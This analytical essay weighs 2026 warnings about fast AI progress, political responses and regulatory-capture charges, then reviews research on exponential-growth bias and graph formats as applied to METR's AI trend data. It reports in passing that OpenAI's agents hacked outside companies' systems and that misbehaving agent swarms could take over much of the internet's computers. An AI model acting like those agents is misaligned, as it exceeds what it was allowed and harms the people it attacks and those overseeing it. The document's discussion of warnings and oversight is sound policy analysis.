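Amodei's September essay was more specific. It cited two cues, the OpenAI incident and a sharp acceleration since the summer that Amodei attributes mainly to AI helping to build AI. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Evaluators could test for that capability in a closed environment by September 2027, without waiting to see whether the damage occurs.

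The essay proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In disaster research terms, the first step is a way to confirm the warning, and the other two are protective actions.

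In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November, with mandatory risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government might get the power to block training or releases. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

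If METR's time horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90. A wait of 60 or 90 days in each generation of models would give evaluators time to examine a model, but would delay any given level of ability by less than one doubling time per generation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, asked in September why AI companies would need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. Sacks also objected when Amodei proposed legislation, calling the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry bends the rules that govern it in its own favor.

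The first objection is fair when applied to a single company, since nothing stops Anthropic from training its models more slowly. It is weaker against a plan for the whole industry, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

The second objection also has some merit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals when all must keep the same pace. Karpf, who has written about technology executives for years, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. A newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds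 that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

A commercial motive makes a warning less informative without making it false. Suppose an official thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and hears a warning from someone who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The official's estimate should rise to 50%. If the warner profits from the warning and would give it 60% of the time instead of 10% when there is no danger, the estimate should rise only to 14%. The official should then look for evidence that doesn't come from the warner, such as an outside evaluator's tests. Sacks's charge is a good reason to do that and to examine who would gain from each proposed rule, but a poor reason to dismiss the warning without checking it.

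Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives. According to Basu, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### How Washington responded

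On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and that it has four layers of controls and auditing, outside evaluators and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Amodei called it "a start".

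Other reactions were less favorable. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports the president's position days after the accord, although Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for AI incidents. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers had come to see AI leaders as a political liability by late October. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observes that nobody seemed willing to slow the race. In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asking for strict limits on the same day.

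The administration's response doesn't fit normalcy bias well. On the day of the accord, Trump said AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution and ordered federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence". Political rhetoric is a poor guide to anyone's forecast, but these statements don't suggest that he expects little change. He also vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The administration seems to disagree with Amodei mainly about how dangerous fast progress is and what would be lost by slowing it, so its response looks more like a deliberate trade-off than a failure to extrapolate.

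### The British government's statement

The UK Prime Minister's Office published a warning, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, on 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in it that humans must always keep control of AI and that a tipping point might be near, after which AI would improve itself without human direction. Burnham has no AI company to protect, although a government may have its own reasons to want a leading role on AI. British officials can also check some of the companies' claims, because the country's AI Security Institute tests leading models.

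The response is again a plan to agree on protective action. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. An agreement that takes a year or more to negotiate could come too late if the tipping point is near, but starting with principles that other countries will accept may be sensible if it is further away.

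| Warning | Visible cue | How officials could check | Action offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies | Ask the companies attacked | Develop tools for slowing AI later |
| Amodei, September | The same incident and faster AI progress | Place evaluators inside companies | Agree on limits, first among democracies |
| Amodei, November | AI passing human ability in more fields | Require tests and audits | Pass a law with speed limits |
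| British government, November | Signs that AI may soon improve itself | Use the government's own testing institute | Negotiate an international compact in 2027 |

### Where the comparison with disasters breaks down

Disaster research describes some of this well. The signs were ambiguous, people looked to one another before reacting, and waiting was easier when the proposed action was vague. Disaster research also explains why a failure can look obvious afterwards. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That may have been normalcy bias, but judging it would require knowing how many other internal warnings the executives received and how many of those were about problems that never happened.

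The comparison fails in more important respects. A public agency reads the river gauges and has the authority to issue flood warnings, whereas AI companies hold the most informative measurements of their systems and decide who may see them. Amodei's June essay proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft, and the September essay compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties, which evaluators working at a company's invitation can't do.

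Flood warnings also come with a practised response. People know what evacuating means, even if they argue about when to do it. Grace notes that an alarm can't produce agreement when some people think the danger calls for a serious discussion and others think it calls for drastic measures. Two officials who fully believe the same warning about AI could respond very differently, because "slow down" might mean waiting 60 days, capping the computing power for a training run or signing a treaty.

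Unlike a flood forecaster, who can't lower the river, Amodei can slow Anthropic down, so people ask why the company keeps building a technology it considers dangerous. He answers that stopping would leave the technology to less careful developers or to authoritarian states. That claim depends on how rivals would behave, so measuring AI's growth rate can't confirm it.

Officials can't judge a warning of AI catastrophe by how often earlier warnings came true, because nobody has such a record. Flood forecasters build one up because rivers rise every year and residents can count the false alarms.

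Grace's observation that people build fire alarms suggests a partial remedy. A government could choose a measurement in advance, decide what will happen when it crosses a certain level, and assign someone outside the companies to monitor it. Anthropic's safety threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, uses a measurement chosen in advance, but Anthropic does the monitoring itself.

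## What corrects growth misjudgments, and whether it would work for AI

Someone who accepts METR's doubling time but still plans for AI systems only slightly better than today's has made a mistake that better information might correct. Psychologists and economists have tried warning people about growth errors, splitting forecasts into steps, changing the units or the graph, and teaching compound interest. Several of these methods improve people's judgments about epidemics and savings, at least briefly.

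### A warning, and a forecast in steps

In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran two experiments on correcting the error, which they report in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In one, some Americans read three sentences before guessing the number of US cases on each day of the past week. They read that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upward more than those of people who got no instruction, though still less than the real count. They also supported social distancing more. But only this group saw the doubling time, so either that number or the warning about imagining a steady increase could have caused the improvement.

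In the other experiment, all participants read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. Half guessed the number 15 days later directly, and the other half first guessed the numbers after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. The group that went in steps gave final estimates that were 173% higher on average, and also supported distancing and a lockdown more.

Wagenaar and Timmers found in 1978 that forecasting year by year made no difference, but their students had to work out the growth rate themselves. In the March 2020 study, each step was exactly one doubling, so people only had to double five times to get a 32-fold increase. Breaking a forecast into steps probably helps most when people already know what to do at each step.

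Before these experiments, Lammers and colleagues had found that conservatives underestimated the growth in cases more than liberals did. They link this to President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus. If people's errors partly depend on whom they trust, teaching them how exponential growth works will correct only some of those errors.

### Doubling times and time gained

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described an imaginary outbreak in four ways to 459 students at Swiss universities, studying subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. In the scenario, a country has 974 cases, growing by 26% a day, and measures such as distancing would cut the growth to 9% a day. Some students saw these growth rates, and others saw the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Some estimated the number of cases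 after 30 days, and others the time until cases reached one million. Schonger and Sele asked everyone not to use a calculator.

| Growth described by | Question about | Underestimated the fast outbreak | Underestimated the benefit of slowing it | Median benefit (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Number of cases | 90% | 94% | 8,600 cases avoided (986,330) |
| Doubling time | Number of cases | 67% | 87% | 82,000 cases avoided (984,271) |
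| Daily growth rate | Time to a million cases | 42% | 44% | 60 days gained (50) |
| Doubling time | Time to a million cases | 21% | 36% | 50 days gained (50) |

Expressing growth as a doubling time helped considerably. The median forecast for the fast outbreak rose from 15,000 cases to 256,000, although the correct answer was about a million. To forecast 30 days ahead, a student told that cases double every three days only has to double ten times, instead of multiplying by 1.26 thirty times to work out growth of 26% a day.

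Questions about time helped even more, because they turn most of the problem into ordinary multiplication. The time a quantity takes to grow from *x*₀ to *N* is

*D* × log₂(*N*/*x*₀)

where *D* is the doubling time. Growing from 974 to a million takes about ten doublings, which is 30 days at three days each or 80 days at eight. Slowing the outbreak therefore gains 10 × (8 − 3), or 50 days. To find the cases avoided, a student would have to calculate two exponential curves and subtract one from the other.

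Mistakes also distort estimates of time less than estimates of case numbers. Suppose a student misremembers the doubling time as four days instead of three. The student will estimate that it takes 40 days to reach a million cases instead of 30, which is a third too long, but will forecast about 176,000 cases on day 30, which is too low by a factor of almost six.

The table counts only underestimates, so it makes the answers about time look more accurate than they were. At least half of the students who saw growth rates thought the measures would gain 60 days or more. Someone might also pick 30 days, the correct time for the fast outbreak to reach a million, without calculating anything.

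Students underestimated the benefit of slowing the outbreak by more than their own forecasts implied. Someone who expects 20,000 cases without the measures and 5,000 with them should say that the measures avoid 15,000. In a further analysis of the students who were asked about numbers of cases, Schonger and Sele compared each student's estimate of the benefit with the difference between that student's two forecasts. Among students who estimated the benefit first, the fitted benefit was only 37% of the difference when they saw growth rates and 14% when they saw doubling times. Among those who forecast both outbreaks first, it was 69% and 81%. Forecasting both outbreaks first seems to help, although the analysis leaves out some inconsistent answers, which probably lowers all four percentages.

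Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Among students who estimated numbers of cases, 83% of those shown growth rates and 91% of those shown doubling times thought that most others had guessed too low. They were asked about this after giving their own answers, so some may have got the idea from the question. Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which people still see even when they recognize it. Knowing the direction of an error also isn't enough to know its size. A student who guessed 15,000 and then tripled it would still have reached less than a twentieth of the correct number.

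### Logarithmic and linear graphs

Ciccione and colleagues found that a logarithmic scale reduced underestimation in their scatterplots. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues found a similar benefit for epidemic curves in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021). They explained both scales to 122 volunteers, showed them the first 20 days of five invented outbreaks, and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. For the two slowest outbreaks, people forecast more accurately on the logarithmic scale. For the faster ones, they did worst with a linear scale that went up to 10,000 cases, which flattened the early growth against the bottom of the graph.

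Two other teams found the opposite. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They give the main figures in a summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020). With the linear graph, 84% correctly identified which of two weeks had more deaths, compared with 41% with the logarithmic one. The average forecast for total deaths a week later was 63,429 with the linear graph and 71,250 with the logarithmic one, while the actual total was 54,256. Both averages were too high, so a method that raised everyone's forecasts would have made them worse.

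Ryan and Evers, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, asked people for forecasts one to ten days ahead, using real case counts in one study and an invented outbreak in another. Logarithmic graphs increased the average error in the analysis Ryan and Evers favour, but not in the one they had registered beforehand. They argue that the registered analysis was too weak and kept obvious outliers. That is reasonable, but they chose the other analysis after seeing the data, so its result deserves less confidence. With either scale, more than 70% of the forecasts were too low.

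Melnik-Leroy and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by distinguishing between reading a graph and forecasting with it. They showed 95 Lithuanian students graphs of the same invented outbreaks in three countries, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Question | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
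| In which period did Spain's cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between two countries change? | 93% | 54% |
| Which country's path will a third country follow? | 60% | 96% |

On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 100 and 1,000 is about 300, but many students read it as about 500. When forecasting a number, students who saw the linear graph guessed too low and those who saw the logarithmic graph guessed too high.

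How far ahead people forecast probably matters too. The deaths in Romano's study rose by 39% in the week that people had to forecast, so there was little compounding to miss. A quantity that grows by 25% a day increases ninefold in ten days, and a straight-line forecast would be far too low.

It is less clear that the scale changes what people want governments to do. Romano and colleagues report effects on support for closing businesses, wearing masks and paying a tax for masks, but none of these answers differed reliably in a simple comparison of the two groups. The differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had read the graph correctly. Because the scale affected whether people read the graph correctly, this adjustment can produce differences that the scale didn't cause.

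For *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (2020), Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues showed 2,500 Canadians a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or none. Support for staying at home was about the same in all three groups. But 54% of participants gave the highest possible score, which left little room for a graph to raise support. By contrast, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, another version of Ryan and Evers's research, reports that logarithmic graphs made people in the United States see the virus as less dangerous and support fewer restrictions.

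### Lessons and calculators

The best evidence that teaching changes real decisions comes from an experiment on a pension scheme in rural China. Song (2020), in *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions*, randomly divided more than 1,000 households into three groups. All three heard an explanation of the scheme. One group also learned what different contributions would pay out after age 60, and another got the same figures plus a lesson in compound interest. Song then checked government records of what people paid in.

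Households that heard only the explanation contributed 133 yuan on average that year. The payout figures raised contributions by 15–19%, and adding the lesson raised them by about 40%. This is a large effect, since at the scheme's 2.5% interest rate, someone who ignored compounding would underestimate a deposit's value after 30 years by only 17%. The lesson may have worked partly by getting people to take the pension seriously. But it had more effect on people who had underestimated compound interest than on those who had overestimated it, which suggests correcting the error mattered too.

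Cordes and colleagues found that calculators mainly help people who know what to calculate. Foltice and Langer (2016), in *In Equations We Trust?*, found that people who knew the compound savings formula made better estimates even without a calculator. But some wrongly applied a version of it to loans and got answers well above the amount originally borrowed.

There is little evidence that the benefits last. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave students a two-slide lesson and asked the same questions again. The share who correctly predicted a country's path on the linear graph rose from 61% to 93%, but the second graph also had more labels, and no group repeated the questions without the lesson. *Exponential growth bias matters* (Foltice and Langer, 2018) compared American college students in different years of study. More of the older students said they had learned about compound interest, yet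 they did no better than the first-year students. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result gives no reason to expect the benefits of one lesson to last for years.

### One AI trend in four formats

METR's latest estimates put the time horizon of leading AI systems at about one working week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. The next table expresses that trend in four ways, using the example of a task that would take a person 50 working weeks. The dates assume that the doubling time stays constant.

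| Format | The trend | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | The horizon grows by 21% a month, or tenfold a year | How long the tasks already are, and what the growth adds up to |
| Doubling time | The horizon doubles every 3.6 months | The starting point, and whether a task twice as long is twice as hard |
| Date for a named task | AI systems will complete a year-long task half the time by about July 2028 | How uncertain the date is, and how often the systems will fail |
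| Time gained | If each doubling took seven months, they would reach that point 19 months later | What would slow the growth, and what slowing it would cost |

A reader who sees only "21% a month" is in the same position as the Swiss students who saw 26% a day. A doubling time should help, and Schonger and Sele recommend finding it with the rule of 72, a popular shortcut that divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. At 9% a day, it correctly gives eight days. But the rule works only when growth per period is fairly small. At AI's pace of tenfold growth a year, an increase of 900%, it gives about one month instead of 3.6. It is therefore better to start from the monthly rate of 21%, which gives 3.4 months.

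The date is the easiest format to picture, and it gives officials a deadline. It can also sound more certain than the evidence allows. None of METR's tasks is close to a year long yet, and the July 2028 date is for systems that still fail half the time. METR originally found that horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, systems would need another eight months or so to reach 80% success on a year-long task.

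Describing a slowdown by the time it gains suits decisions about slowing down, because evaluators and legislators also measure their work in months. Describing the same slowdown by task length makes it sound much larger. In July 2028 the horizon would be about seven and a half weeks with a seven-month doubling time, compared with 50 weeks at the faster pace. Both descriptions are correct, and giving both makes it harder for campaigners for or against a slowdown to use only the one that suits their argument.

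Anyone who publishes a graph of the trend could also show it on both a logarithmic and a linear scale. On a logarithmic graph, the point halfway between 10 and 100 hours is about 32 hours, but the Lithuanian results suggest that many readers would take it for about 50. Extra labels between the main lines might prevent this. Values are easier to read on a linear graph, but the latest systems make all the earlier progress look flat.

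Better formats would not help people who start from an outdated idea of what AI can do. Someone who thinks the current horizon is an hour will make a forecast 40 times too low, even with the right doubling time and perfect arithmetic. Any growth figure should therefore appear with the current level and its date.

### When the correction goes too far

Lammers, Crusius and Gast raised people's estimates, but higher estimates are not always more accurate. Someone who assumed on 18 March 2020 that the US case count would keep doubling every three days would have predicted more than twice the actual number for 8 April, because growth slowed.

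An official who learns to calculate compound growth and then extends METR's trend line could make the same mistake. One safeguard is to work out several scenarios before choosing a date. Each of these scenarios starts from a one-week horizon in November 2026.

| What happens to growth | When the horizon reaches 50 weeks |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months | Early 2028 |
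| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Mid-2028 |
| Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, starting at 3.6 months | Mid-2029 |
| Every doubling takes seven months | Early 2030 |
| Growth levels off at 20 weeks | Never |

Readers may still pick whichever row they like best, or assume the middle one is most likely. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving each scenario a probability and saying what evidence would change that probability.

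Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to take those probabilities seriously. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the square of the gap between a stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the question is whether METR's horizon will exceed two working weeks by the end of March 2027. It would be about 2.4 weeks if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 1.6 weeks if it doubled every seven months. Someone who gives this an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

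One result would prove little, because METR's estimates for individual models are so uncertain. But over dozens of questions, a forecaster who keeps giving high probabilities to advances that don't arrive, or low probabilities to ones that do, will score badly. Scoring can't quickly test a forecast for 2035, but it can show whether the forecaster has been too high or too low on questions that have already been resolved.

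### An experiment with AI trends

None of the experiments above tested these formats on an AI trend. Meikle's studies included questions about AI, but they varied how fast it grew and what would follow, not how the growth was expressed. A direct test could randomly assign each participant to see an AI trend in one of the four formats in the table.

Every participant would forecast three series, each long enough to show whether growth was steady, speeding up or starting to slow. Half would be told that the numbers describe AI, and half that they describe an unfamiliar technology with no obvious dangers. If people forecast less growth only when told the numbers describe AI, what they believe or want to believe about AI is a more likely cause than difficulty understanding compounding.

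The series that slows down is the most important part of the design because it shows whether a format helps people recognize growth or only makes them expect more of it. If a format raises forecasts for all three series, it has only made people expect more growth. A useful format would reduce errors on the steady and accelerating series without increasing them on the slowing one. Participants should also give a range that they are 80% sure contains the answer, since someone who can't tell whether a trend will continue should give a wide range.

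Schonger and Sele calculated that they needed 97 people in each group to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in the share who were biased. Four formats and two labels make eight groups, so this experiment would need 776 people, plus extra to cover dropouts. The researchers should test everyone again after three months. In the first session, they should also ask each person for one forecast of a real AI measure that can be scored by the second. They should recruit some officials and AI researchers, because students and online volunteers may respond differently from the people who make decisions about AI.
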